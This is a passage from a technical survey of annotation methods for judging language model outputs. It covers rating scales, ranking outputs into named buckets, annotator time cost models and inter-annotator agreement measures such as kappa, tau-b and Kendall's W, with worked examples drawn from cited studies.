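Several projects try to keep the annotator's scale steady by showing a few outputs together while still asking for a score for each. The annotator can then use the other outputs as reference points. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) combined this idea with magnitude estimation in *RankME*. In magnitude estimation, people score an item relative to a reference. For example, if the reference counts as 100, an output that seems half as good gets 50. They found that this method produced significantly more reliable and consistent ratings than traditional ones. But such a score shows absolute quality only if the quality of the reference is already known.

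Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018), in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, had annotators rank and score five items at a time. Their method, EASL, keeps two running totals for each item, α and β. A score s between 0 and 1 adds s to α and 1 − s to β, and the estimate for the item is

(α − 1) / (α + β − 2)

Suppose both totals start at 1 and two annotators score an item 0.8 and 0.6. The totals become 2.4 and 1.6, so the estimate is 1.4/2 = 0.7. With this starting point the estimate is always the average score, so any advantage has to come from how EASL chooses which items to show. In each round it picks the items with the most uncertain estimates and shows each with four others that probably have similar scores. Annotators therefore spend more of their time on items that are hard to tell apart. However, the measure of uncertainty is crude, because scores of 1.0 and 0.4 would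 give the same totals as 0.8 and 0.6, even though the annotators disagree far more.

Sakaguchi and Van Durme tested EASL on judging how common words are, judging the political leaning of texts and ranking translation systems. On more than one of these tasks, two judgements per item gave about the same quality as the usual three, which would allow a 50% larger dataset for the same money. A project with six outputs per prompt would gain less, because five of the six fit on one screen, leaving little choice about which outputs to show together.

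cESA is the closest of these methods to named buckets. Annotators see several translations of a document, mark the errors and score each translation from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The instructions divide the scale into five named bands, from "not acceptable" (0 to 20) to "very good" (85 to 100), and define each one. A translation scored between 45 and 60, for instance, is "acceptable", which means it conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision. An annotator who gives two translations 95 and 90 has put both in the top band and ranked one above the other, all in one step. If they seem equally good, the annotator can give both 90.

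Zouhar and colleagues first compared ordinary ESA with a version of cESA that also showed one translation at a time, so only the scale, the instructions and a tutorial differed. The average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points with ESA to 13.4 with cESA. This gives some support for named levels, although the tutorial may explain part of the drop.

They then varied the number of translations on screen. Professional translators judged ten English-to-Japanese translations of each of 38 documents, nine by machine translation systems and one by a human. The gap between annotators was 20.0 points with one translation on screen, 19.0 with two, 17.0 with three and 19.0 with four. The annotators also worked faster with two or more, but they didn't become clearly more consistent with themselves. When an annotator scored the same translation twice, the gap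 was 9.7 points with one on screen and 10.5 with three.

Showing translations together could bring back the bias that WMT had wanted to avoid in 2016. In this experiment the bias was small, and a translation lost about half a point on average when it appeared with stronger ones. The layout had a larger effect. Every system's average was at least 5 points higher with two translations on screen than with one, and the weakest system rose from 58.0 to 68.7, which moved it into the "good" band. Scores collected in different layouts therefore aren't interchangeable, even with the same definitions. A developer who wants to compare this year's scores with last year's should keep the same layout and have annotators rescore some of the old outputs.

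### Language models as raters

When a language model rates outputs, it may use only a few of the values on the scale. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked five models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families to score political texts from 1 to 9, and the scores clustered on a few numbers. When rating how negative campaign advertisements were, the largest Llama model gave most of them either 1 or 8. On scales from 0 to 100, models tend to choose multiples of 5 or 10. A nine-point scale can thus become two or three undefined buckets.

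The models' scores also clustered at different numbers. Licht and colleagues measured agreement between models with Krippendorff's alpha, the statistic that Tang and colleagues used for summaries. When the models rated how much fear survey answers about immigration expressed, alpha ranged from 0.08 to 0.78 depending on the pair of models.

One remedy is to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it before answering. If a model gives 6 a probability of 60%, 7 a probability of 30% and 8 a probability of 10%, its usual answer is 6, but the weighted average is 6.5. Another text with the same usual answer might average 6.1. The weighted averages gave better measurements than the models' pairwise comparisons, which were better than their plain scores. Weighting helps less when a model is nearly certain of one number, as the larger Llama model often was.

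The human judgements in this test came from pairwise comparisons, which may have favoured the models' comparisons over their scores. If so, the weighted averages succeeded despite that disadvantage. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may spread their scores differently.

*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia et al., 2025) examines when an imperfect judge's scores are enough to rank models correctly without human labels. If answers are graded on two levels, such as correct and incorrect, fairly weak assumptions are enough. The ranking is right as long as the judge passes correct answers more often than wrong ones and treats all models alike. For example, suppose a judge passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model with 60% correct answers then gets a pass rate of 60%, and a model with 40% correct answers gets 50%. The gap between the models shrinks from 20 points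 to 10, but their order stays the same.

With three or more levels, the same assumptions no longer guarantee the right order. In the following example, a judge sorts 100 outputs from each of two models into bad, acceptable and good, which count as 1, 2 and 3. The lower rows show the true quality of the outputs if the judge's only mistake is to mark one in five acceptable outputs as bad.

| | Bad | Acceptable | Good | Average |
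|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, model X | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Judge's labels, model Y | 40 | 16 | 44 | 2.04 |
| True quality, model X | 5 | 75 | 20 | 2.15 |
| True quality, model Y | 36 | 20 | 44 | 2.08 |

Y is better if the judge is accurate, but X is better if the judge is too harsh on acceptable outputs. The labels are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them which model is better, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't help.

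This result matters here because bucket ranking uses three levels: good, acceptable and bad. Models with very different scores can still have a clear order. When scores are close, a project can have people label a sample of the same outputs to see whether the judge is too harsh on acceptable ones.

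## Time and effort for annotators

Anyone who pays annotators by the hour needs to know how many useful judgements they make per hour. The number of decisions is only part of the answer, because an annotator may read for several minutes before making a choice that takes a few seconds.

### A simple cost model

An annotator's time on a task goes into reading the prompt, reading the outputs and making decisions:

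time = (prompt readings × time per prompt) + (output readings × time per output) + (decisions × time per decision)

As an invented example, suppose that reading the prompt takes 60 seconds, reading an output takes 40 and making a decision takes 5. Bucket ranking of A to F, with ordering inside the buckets, requires six placements and four comparisons, which take 60 + 6 × 40 + 10 × 5 = 350 seconds. Comparing all 15 pairs as separate tasks takes 15 × (60 + 2 × 40 + 5) = 2,175 seconds, about six times as long.

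Almost all of the difference is rereading. With separate tasks, the annotator reads the prompt 14 extra times and makes 24 extra readings of outputs, which adds 1,800 seconds. The five extra decisions add only 25. The same model gives these totals for other ways of judging the six outputs:

| Method | Prompt readings | Output readings | Decisions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-worst scaling, one set of six | 1 | 6 | 2 | 310 |
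| Buckets only | 1 | 6 | 6 | 330 |
| Ratings, all outputs on one screen | 1 | 6 | 6 | 330 |
| Buckets, then order inside them | 1 | 6 | 10 | 350 |
| Strict ranking, most efficient sort | 1 | 6 | up to 10 | up to 350 |
| Ratings, one output per task | 6 | 6 | 6 | 630 |
| All pairs, one pair per task | 15 | 30 | 15 | 2,175 |

*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) recommends comparing all pairs in almost every application if cost doesn't matter, and treats rankings of small groups as a cheaper approximation.

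In the table, strict ranking takes no longer than bucket ranking, so most of the saving comes from showing the outputs together. Bucket ranking can still save time because the annotator doesn't have to order the outputs inside each bucket. At 5 seconds per comparison, this saves only 20 seconds here, but these comparisons are the hardest. If each took 30 seconds, it would save two minutes.

Named buckets can also reduce rereading within the task, because comparing two outputs may require going back to a text read several minutes ago, while placing an output in a bucket does not. If each comparison requires skimming both outputs again, at 20 seconds per output, the four comparisons inside the buckets add 160 seconds, for a total of 510, while ten comparisons for a strict ranking add 400, for a total of 750. The gap is smaller if the annotator inserts each output into the ranking immediately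 after reading it. This takes at most 11 comparisons, but each requires skimming only one output again, so the total is at most 575 seconds.

### Six outputs or two new prompts

Bucket ranking may be better compared with labelling single pairs on new prompts than with labelling all 15 pairs from the same prompt. A single pair on a new prompt takes 145 seconds in this model, so in 350 seconds an annotator can either rank six outputs or compare about two pairs, each on a new prompt. Bucket ranking is the better use of that time only if its 15 pairs are more useful to the project than 2.4 pairs from new prompts. That depends on how important prompt diversity is to the project, and on how much the overlapping pairs from one prompt add to each other in training.

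Ranking six outputs is a more efficient use of annotators' time when the prompt is long. If reading the outputs takes nearly all the time, ranking six takes about as long as comparing three pairs of new outputs. It can take longer only when annotators spend much of their time making decisions.

### How long reading takes

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* reports how long annotators took to compare long responses to deliberately difficult questions. Choosing between two responses took 419 seconds. When annotators also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each, it took 455 seconds, only 9% longer.

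Annotators marked about ten passages per pair, and 36 seconds is hardly enough time to find that many, so they probably found most of them while reading. The researchers' explanation is that even a plain choice requires careful reading and reasoning about one's preferences. Their timings don't separate the reading from the reasoning, but they suggest that recording a more detailed judgement adds little time once an annotator has done both. If so, ordering outputs inside buckets might also add little time, although it requires annotators to decide between outputs of similar quality, which highlighting doesn't.

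Annotators also read at very different speeds. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each, judging every pair on six dimensions. Their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Reading both stories at 240 words a minute, a fairly typical adult speed, would take just over four minutes, so the fastest student must have read unusually quickly or skimmed. The students' pace stayed steady over the 60 pairs, which is mild evidence that annotators don't start to rush as they tire.

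Short items leave less reading to save. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants took about 10 seconds to rate a caption, much of it spent reading, and comparing captions was not significantly faster. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), participants who chose between two videos of computer-generated gestures finished each page about 6 seconds faster than those who rated the videos. Saving a few seconds would hardly matter for a task that takes seven minutes, though it matters a lot for captions.

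The cost model also omits training. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), reviewers for a mental health benchmark saw several models' responses to a prompt together. They scored each response on several attributes, flagged risks and highlighted the evidence. They spent 163 hours on 4,924 judgements, or about two minutes per response and ten minutes per set of five.

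Calibrating the experts and training the reviewers took another 55 hours and accounted for 38% of the $10,528 spent on human evaluation. Annotators need similar preparation to use named buckets. On a small project, this preparation could take more time than the buckets save across all the prompts.

### Sorting colleges into bins

The most direct test of bucketing used college names instead of texts. In *Ranking for Decision Making*, Kuhlman (2020) reports an experiment in which 144 crowd workers used a tool to create personal college rankings. Each worker entered preferences in one of three ways: sorting colleges into high, medium and low bins, ranking them in a strict list, or arranging them in ordered pairs. A machine learning model then used these preferences to rank all the colleges.

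| | Bins | Strict list | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 45 | 49 | 50 |
| Average minutes entering preferences | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Average colleges added | 69.9 | 18.6 | 12.7 |
| Average ordered pairs for the model | 2,185 | 401 | 4.5 |

Workers spent similar amounts of time with each method, but those using bins added nearly four times as many colleges as those making a list. Dividing the averages gives about 3 seconds per college for bins, 10 for the list and 17 for pairs. This supports the idea that people find rough placements easier than exact ones, although the workers reported no clear difference in satisfaction or ease of use.

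The result is weaker evidence about long answers, which take much longer to read than a college name. If bins also saved 7 seconds per output, annotators would finish six outputs 42 seconds sooner, a modest saving on a task of about 350 seconds and a negligible one on a task of half an hour.

Workers also decided how many colleges to enter, so the experiment measured how much sorting they were willing to do with each tool rather than how long they needed to sort the same set. Kuhlman did not check whether workers placed colleges less carefully when they added more. He suggests that people may also want to order items within bins but leaves that for future work, so the dissertation has no timings for the full two-step procedure.

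In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts judged a simulated robot's movements for 21 minutes with each of two tools, one for comparing groups and one for comparing pairs. Their preferences contained fewer errors when they compared groups (10.8%) than pairs (12.8%). Group comparisons also produced the better robot behaviour in seven of ten sessions, but this is weak evidence, because if the tools were equally good, one would do better in at least seven sessions about a third of the time. The study did not test comparisons of text.

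### Ranking five summaries

*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) offers better evidence on text. The study compared strict ranking with seven-point ratings on summaries of 100 news articles. Each article had five summaries, four from automatic systems and one reference. For each method, 60 crowd workers judged how coherent the summaries were, and 60 judged how repetitive they were. The workers didn't need to read the articles.

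Steen and Markert measured how much working time each method needed before its scores for the five sources of summaries resembled the results of the full study. This measures effort better than minutes per task, because a fast method may need more judgements to give a stable result.

For coherence, ranking was more efficient than rating. For repetition, rating was more efficient at first, but ranking caught up as the workers did more, because each ranking took less work. Most summaries had received the top rating for avoiding repetition, and workers said these were hard to rank. They could not record ties, so they had to put summaries in order even when none had a problem. Bucket ranking, which Steen and Markert did not test, would have let them group those summaries together.

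They also found that a fixed budget gives more reliable system scores when each summary gets one judgement than when several workers judge the same one, because the time saved can be spent on more articles. A project that follows this advice still needs some repeated judgements to measure agreement. The finding applies only to comparing systems and may not hold for training data.

### Four methods on the same eight texts

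*Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* (Popp, Keck and colleagues, 2025) compares the time and effort needed to evaluate language model outputs with four methods. GPT-4 and three other models answered the question "Why are listening tests conducted?" using a short passage from the intranet of the researchers' institute, the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits in Germany. The researchers kept one good and one bad answer from each model. Some of the bad answers were nonsense, including one that contained only the letters A to E.

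Twenty people judged the eight texts under supervision, five with each method. The people who gave five-point ratings or yes/no answers saw each text once and judged it on ten criteria, such as correctness and readability. The people who compared pairs saw all 28 pairs and used the same ten criteria for each. The best-worst group saw 28 sets of four texts, but judged each set on only one criterion, either honesty or comprehensibility.

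The researchers then estimated how many participants each method would need to tell the eight texts apart, and what they would cost at €12 an hour:

| Method | Times a text appeared | Choices | Average minutes | Projected participants | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 8 | 80 | 26 | 13 | €69 |
| Yes/no agreement | 8 | 80 | 33 | 160 | €1,044 |
| Best-worst scaling | 112 | 56 | 38 | 153 | €1,170 |
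| All pairs | 56 | 280 | 61 | 187 | €2,297 |

Comparing the four models instead of the eight texts was projected to cost €169 with ratings, €2,179 with best-worst scaling, €2,492 with yes/no agreement and €3,673 with pairs. GPT-4 came first with all four methods, but the order of the other models varied.

Comparing pairs appears to take 33 times as much total annotator time as rating to tell the texts apart, but most of that gap comes from the projected number of participants. Each person took only 2.3 times as long to compare pairs as to give ratings. The rest comes from needing 187 people for pairs instead of 13 for ratings, and the researchers estimated both numbers from five people per method. They consider five enough to estimate each method's efficiency but too few to compare the models. However, the efficiency estimates depend on how clearly those five people separated the texts, so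 they are very uncertain too. Thirteen raters may be enough when some answers are nonsense, but probably not when all eight are competent.

The average times are more informative, but they don't isolate the effect of the method either. The best-worst group would have needed longer if they had judged every set on all ten criteria. Each method also had different participants, and in the story comparisons one person took almost four times as long as another. The difference between 26 and 33 minutes could easily be due to who was in each group. Popp and colleagues did not test whether people would give the same answers again, so a faster method might also be less reliable.

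The study didn't test bucket ranking. The most similar method it tested was rating, since both require only one full reading of each text. But the raters made 80 choices about eight texts, while sorting the same texts by overall quality would take eight placements, plus any comparisons inside the buckets.

The study does suggest that comparing all pairs takes less time than the annotation-time model and its invented figure of 2,175 seconds imply. Each text appeared seven times as often in the pairs condition as in the ratings condition, and participants made 3.5 times as many choices, but they needed only 2.3 times as long. They evidently didn't read every text from the beginning each time, and some said they had started skimming because the content was so repetitive. Later comparisons may therefore get less attention.

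Three of the five people who compared pairs found it tedious or exhausting. Two said similar texts made decisions harder and slower. The best-worst group complained less about repetition and more about having to pick a best and a worst text, though the researchers think the task felt lighter partly because it used only two criteria. In the yes/no group, two people wanted an option such as "partly true". Bucket ranking would address several of these complaints by showing each text once, offering a middle level and allowing ties. Ranking can still be repetitive, as some of OpenAI's labellers reported in their survey.

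### Scrolling and layout

The page layout also affected the Fraunhofer participants' work. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues analysed the same sessions and found that people brought up scrolling in 70% of the interviews about pairs and ratings. On those pages, each criterion had its own question, so participants had to scroll back up to check the text. All five raters found this frustrating. The pages for best-worst scaling and yes/no agreement were shorter because they put the questions in one compact grid.

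Their timings also show that reading doesn't always take most of the time. On average, raters spent 2 minutes 13 seconds on the answer containing only the letters A to E, and 2 minutes 28 seconds on GPT-4's better answer, which had three sentences. With short texts and ten criteria, raters spent most of their time finding, understanding and answering the questions. A project that asks for one overall judgement would avoid much of this work, whichever method it used.

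The researchers redesigned the ratings page to keep the text visible during scrolling and fit the questions into a single grid, which cut the page's length by about half. Five new participants then rated the same eight texts and had no complaints about how easy they were to see or read. But the participants took longer, by an average of 16 minutes according to the researchers, although the times for the individual pages suggest just under 14.

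Most of the extra time went into written comments. The new page asked for them more clearly, and participants wrote an average of 177 words instead of 52. The ratings also became slightly more consistent, and participants chose the middle of the scale 33 times instead of 59. The researchers suggest that the new page encouraged slower, more careful thinking. But they had also changed the labels on the rating scale, and the five participants were different people, who may have worked differently anyway.

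*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) recommends eliminating scrolling because it tires annotators and wastes time, and warns that repetitive labelling increases fatigue and frustration. Scrolling is hard to avoid when six long answers share a screen. Bucket ranking reduces the number of times a project shows each output, but the annotator may scroll back and forth between outputs instead. Keeping the prompt and bucket definitions in view would help, as would shrinking each answer to its first line once the annotator has placed it, provided that one click reopens the full text.

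## Agreement between annotators

A fast method is of little use if a second annotator would judge the same outputs differently. Agreement between annotators is the usual check, but different ways of measuring it can give very different figures for the same judgements.

### Agreement on buckets

Suppose a second, stricter annotator sorts the six answers about the sea:

| | Good | Acceptable | Bad |
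|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | A, D | B, E, F | C |
| Second annotator | A | D, B | E, F, C |

Raw agreement is the share of outputs that both annotators put in the same bucket. They agree on A, B and C, three of the six outputs, or 50%.

Some of this agreement could be luck. The first annotator puts 2 of 6 outputs in "good" and the second puts 1 of 6 there. If both sorted at random at those rates, they would both choose "good" for 2/6 × 1/6 = 2/36 of the outputs. The same sum gives 6/36 for "acceptable" and 3/36 for "bad", so chance agreement is 11/36, or 31%. Cohen's kappa shows how far the annotators got from chance towards perfect agreement:

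kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When two annotators' observed agreement is 0.50 and the agreement expected by chance is 0.31, Cohen's kappa is (0.50 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.28. Fleiss's kappa also corrects for chance, but for more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and can be used even if some annotators skipped some outputs.

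Plain kappa counts a disagreement between "good" and "acceptable" the same as one between "good" and "bad". Weighted kappa accounts for the distance between buckets. The most common version gives a one-bucket disagreement a weight of 1 and a two-bucket disagreement a weight of 4. The two annotators are never more than one bucket apart, so their weighted kappa is 0.61, more than twice their plain kappa. Alpha has a similar option for ordered categories. For named buckets, a weighted measure is usually better.

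Kappa also falls when annotators put most outputs in one bucket, because they would then often agree by chance. If two annotators agree on 80% of outputs and use the three buckets equally, kappa is 0.70. If each puts 80% of outputs in "acceptable" and 10% in each of the others, kappa is only 0.41 for the same raw agreement. A low kappa can therefore result from very similar outputs rather than careless annotators.

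### Agreement on order

The second annotator put D, E and F one bucket lower than the first did, but did not reverse the order of any pair. Both could have the same order in mind (A, then D, then B, then E and F, then C) and draw the bucket boundaries in different places.

Kendall's tau-b measures agreement on order. It starts from the pairs that both annotators order. If they order a pair the same way, the pair is concordant, and if they order it in opposite ways, it is discordant. The formula is

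tau-b = (concordant − discordant) / √(pairs the first annotator orders × pairs the second annotator orders)

Tau-b ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Each annotator orders 11 of the 15 pairs. Eight pairs are concordant and none are discordant, so tau-b is 8/√(11 × 11) = 8/11, or about 0.73. It is below 1 only because some pairs, such as A and D, were ordered by one annotator and tied by the other.

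Ordering outputs within buckets can reveal disagreements that bucket labels alone don't show. The first annotator originally ranked E above B within "acceptable", while the second put B in a higher bucket than E. Counting the first annotator's ranking makes B and E a reversed pair and lowers tau-b slightly, to 0.70.

With more than two annotators, researchers often report Kendall's W, which summarises the whole group in one number. The first step is to add up the ranks each output received, using fractional ranks for ties:

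| | A | D | B | E | F | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Second annotator | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

If the annotators agree, some totals will be very low and others very high. If they don't, the totals will all be close to the average, which is 7 here. The squared distances from that average add up to S = 53.5. For m annotators and n outputs,

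W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n) − mT)

where T corrects for ties by adding t³ − t for every group of t tied outputs. Each annotator has one group of two and one of three, so T is 60 and W is 642/720, or 0.89.

That value is higher than the tau-b of 0.73, but it doesn't necessarily show better agreement, because W is never negative and unrelated rankings by m annotators give an average W of about 1/m, which is 0.5 for two annotators and 0.2 for five. The average Spearman correlation between annotators, which is the ordinary correlation between their ranks, equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), or 0.78 in the example.

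The formula for W also needs fractional ranks. Dense ranks, which leave no gaps after ties, would give these two annotators a W of only 0.18.

### How ties change the figures

Even raw agreement on pairs depends on how ties are counted. The two annotators order eight pairs the same way and both tie E with F. In the other six pairs, one annotator sees a tie and the other a difference. Counting only identical answers as agreement gives 9 of 15, or 60%. Giving half credit when only one annotator sees a tie raises this to 80%, and leaving out every pair with a tie raises it to 100%.

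| Measure, for the same two annotators | Result |
|---|---|
| Same bucket | 50% |
| Kappa on buckets | 0.28 |
| Weighted kappa on buckets | 0.61 |
| Same answer on a pair | 60% |
| Same answer on a pair, half credit for one tie | 80% |
| Same answer on pairs that both order | 100% |
| Tau-b | 0.73 |
| Kendall's W | 0.89 |

Suppose the project forbids ties, and both annotators order the outputs inside each bucket by tossing a coin. They still agree on the eight pairs, and on average they agree on half of the other seven. Raw agreement on pairs rises from 60% to about 77%, because there are two possible answers instead of three. Tau-b falls from 0.73 to about 0.53, because the coin tosses create reversals. Forbidding ties therefore appears to improve agreement by one measure and worsen it by the other, even though the annotators' opinions haven't changed.

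The best-known agreement figures for ranked model outputs come from Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper. The labellers who produced the model's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A second group, whose work was not used for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. The labellers could mark ties, but the paper doesn't explain how the agreement rate treats them. If the rate covers only pairs that both labellers ordered, chance agreement is about 50%, and 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. If ties count as a third answer and all three answers are equally common, kappa is about 0.59.

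The gap between the groups is also surprising, because OpenAI had screened the first group partly on how well their rankings agreed with its researchers' rankings, while the second group took no screening test. Screening people for agreement with researchers evidently doesn't guarantee that they will agree more with one another.

### Choices and ratings from the same people

The fairest way to compare two annotation methods is to have the same people judge the same items with both, then convert the answers to one format. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts and 50 paintings in each. They rated each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs per category on the same qualities, with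 ties allowed.

The researchers then turned each expert's answers into a ranking of the 50 paintings. The average Spearman correlation between two experts was 0.739 for comparisons and 0.621 for ratings. Kendall's W was 0.795 and 0.697, but this is nearly the same result on another scale, not further evidence. Kendall's tau was almost the same for both methods, at 0.552 and 0.532, probably because ratings on five levels leave many paintings tied. Tau is usually much lower than Spearman's correlation when there are few ties, but tends to be close to it when there are many.

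These rankings also favour comparisons because each expert compared each painting with about 24 others on each quality but rated it only once, so errors in single comparisons had more chance to cancel out. Agreement on individual pairs is a better test. Zhao and colleagues worked out which painting in each of the 612 pairs had the higher rating, or whether the two were tied, and compared the results with the experts' direct choices. Fleiss's kappa was 0.373 for the choices and 0.306 for the ratings. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs by their direct choices and on 28.7% by their ratings.

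That is a moderate advantage for comparisons, though the experts had already seen every painting when they started comparing. The comparisons also took about 108 hours of expert time, while the ratings took about 7.

Without the conversion, the advantage would have looked very large. All five experts gave the same rating to only 5.7% of paintings, but they all made the same choice on 42.4% of pairs. However, five people choosing at random would all agree about 1.2% of the time with three possible answers, and only 0.16% of the time with five. The researchers warn against comparing the two figures directly.

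The ratings also show how much strictness can vary. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, although all of them could consult reference paintings for each level. Experts in different categories rated different paintings, which may explain part of the range. Even so, giving annotators definitions and examples of "good" and "acceptable" doesn't guarantee that they will all draw the line in the same place.

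In one of the study's tests, which resembled bucket ranking, the experts discussed the paintings and sorted them into high, medium and low tiers for overall quality. Rankings from comparisons put three paintings from different tiers in the right order 92% of the time, and rankings from ratings did so 86% of the time. Because the experts discussed the paintings together, the test doesn't show whether they would have agreed on the tiers if each had sorted alone.

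### The same test on language model outputs

With text, the advantage of comparisons over separate ratings nearly disappears. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) used 720 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, each with two model responses. Thirty-three annotators from a graduate computer science course rated each response separately from 1 to 5. At another time, the same people chose the better response, or neither, and marked how big the difference was. Two annotators judged each item.

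| | Separate ratings | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the original scale | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same preference | 54% | 59% |
| Same preference, or at least one "no preference" | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa on preferences | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The last three rows convert the ratings into preferences. Ratings do better in two rows and choices in the other two, all by small margins. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude there is no evidence that choosing between responses gives better data than rating them.

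Changing the format often changed people's answers. Annotators' choices matched the preferences implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time, barely more often than two different people made the same choice (59%). The difference is clearer in weighted kappa, which was 0.50 for the same person in two formats and 0.40 for two people in one format. Most of the mismatches involved "no preference" in one of the two formats, and only 12% were outright reversals.

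Annotators also disagreed on mostly different items in the two formats. Among the items on which two annotators were at least three points apart in one format, only about a quarter had a gap that large in the other. If the disagreement arose simply because some prompts are hard to judge, the overlap should have been much larger. A project therefore can't assume that the prompts that are difficult to rate will also be difficult in a bucket ranking.

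Removing the contentious items raised weighted kappa to 0.70 for ratings and 0.72 for choices. The researchers had picked out those items because annotators disagreed on them, so agreement was bound to rise. A dataset's published agreement figure may come from before or after this kind of cleaning, which is worth checking.

### When ratings and choices conflict

The earlier study *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found an even larger mismatch. It collected ratings from 1 to 7 and choices between two responses, with "equal" allowed. Human ratings and choices conflicted in 59.4% of cases across 500 pairs. The paper's introduction gives 58%, but according to the detailed results that figure is for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which judged a much larger set.

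Thirteen people gave the ratings and thirteen others made the choices, so this figure mixes the effect of the format with ordinary disagreement between people. It doesn't mean that people contradicted themselves more than half the time. In most of the conflicts, one format gave "equal" and the other gave a winner. This happened in about 45% of all cases, while the formats gave opposite winners in only 14.2%.

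Ratings and choices still matched poorly. They matched in 40.6% of cases, compared with about 33% expected by chance given how often each answer occurred, which gives a kappa of only 0.11. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time, compared with half by guessing.

Annotators using the same format didn't agree with each other much more often than ratings agreed with choices. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choice with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the match between ratings and choices in the same way gives about 63%. The two figures aren't quite equivalent, because one uses a majority vote, but much of the conflict between ratings and choices may have little to do with the format.

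The two formats conflicted more often when the responses were similarly rated. The ratings of the two responses differed by an average of 1.58 points when the formats picked the same winner and 1.28 points when they picked different winners. This difference is in the expected direction but modest, so a large gap in one person's ratings doesn't guarantee that another person would choose the same response.

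*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) shows the effect of similarity more clearly. Three raters compared 400 pairs of responses from models playing the caregiver in dementia-care conversations. Each pair had one response from the researchers' model and one from another system. Fleiss's kappa was 0.52 overall but 0.78 for pairs where the other system was Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model that was easier to beat, even though the method was the same. Agreement figures from two projects may therefore differ simply because one had more varied outputs.

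### Rankings with and without ties

Steen and Markert compared seven-point ratings with strict ranking for five summaries per article, which is the closest thing to a trial of ranking on text. For coherence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43 with ranking and 0.22 with ratings. For repetition, it was higher with ratings (0.27) than with ranking (0.18).

Differences in strictness between annotators probably explain part of the gain for coherence, because they affect ratings but not rankings. For repetition, Steen and Markert suspect that the ban on ties lowered agreement, since workers had to order summaries that were equally good. Bucket ranking, which allows ties, might therefore have raised agreement.

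All four alphas are low, but the summarisation systems' average scores were very stable, with a split-half reliability between 0.91 and 0.98. Disagreements about single outputs largely cancelled out in the averages, as they did with best-worst scaling on news summaries.

In *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (Kim and Kim, 2026), three professional translators used rank slots in Label Studio, with ties allowed, to rank five Korean versions of each of 886 English segments. They could read the whole document and go back to change their rankings. The average tau-b between two translators was 0.71, and Kendall's W was 0.74.

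The W and tau-b figures don't fit together well. For three annotators, a W of 0.74 corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.61, and tau-b is rarely higher than Spearman's correlation for the same rankings. Kim and Kim converted the translators' answers to dense ranks before analysing them, which would make W too low if they used those ranks to calculate it. However, their average ranks for the five versions add up to 15, as fractional ranks would. The tau-b is probably the safer figure.

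A tau-b of 0.71 is high for this kind of task, and almost the same as in the A-to-F example. It looks better than the kappa of 0.357 from WMT's last campaign with five rank slots, but the measures and the material were different. One of the five Korean versions was clearly worse than the rest, with an average rank of 4.49, so translators who noticed this would agree with each other on up to four of the ten pairs. The study also didn't compare rank slots with another method, so it can't show whether they caused the good agreement.

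Nobody seems to have published a trial that compares bucket ranking with another method on the same outputs, although one may exist under a different name. A useful trial would give the same outputs to similar groups of annotators, convert all their answers to pairs, and report reversed pairs separately from pairs that only one annotator tied. It would also need to report agreement on the bucket labels, since annotators could easily agree on the order but disagree on the labels, as in the example. The labels are the main reason to prefer named buckets to a plain ranking.

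### Agreeing on the wrong thing

The quickest way to raise agreement is to give annotators a simple rule. The prompt about the sea asks for two sentences, so a project could tell annotators to put every longer answer in "bad". They would then agree almost perfectly, since sentences are easy to count, but they would put correct three-sentence answers in the same bucket as C, which is factually wrong.

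*Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen unintentionally. Six pairs of researchers started from the same one-line definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness, and each pair wrote its own guidelines for rating chatbot replies on these qualities from 1 to 5. Two pairs kept rating the same 50 replies, discussing their differences after each round, until their average kappa reached 0.7. The other four pairs moved to new replies after each discussion, and none of them reached 0.7.

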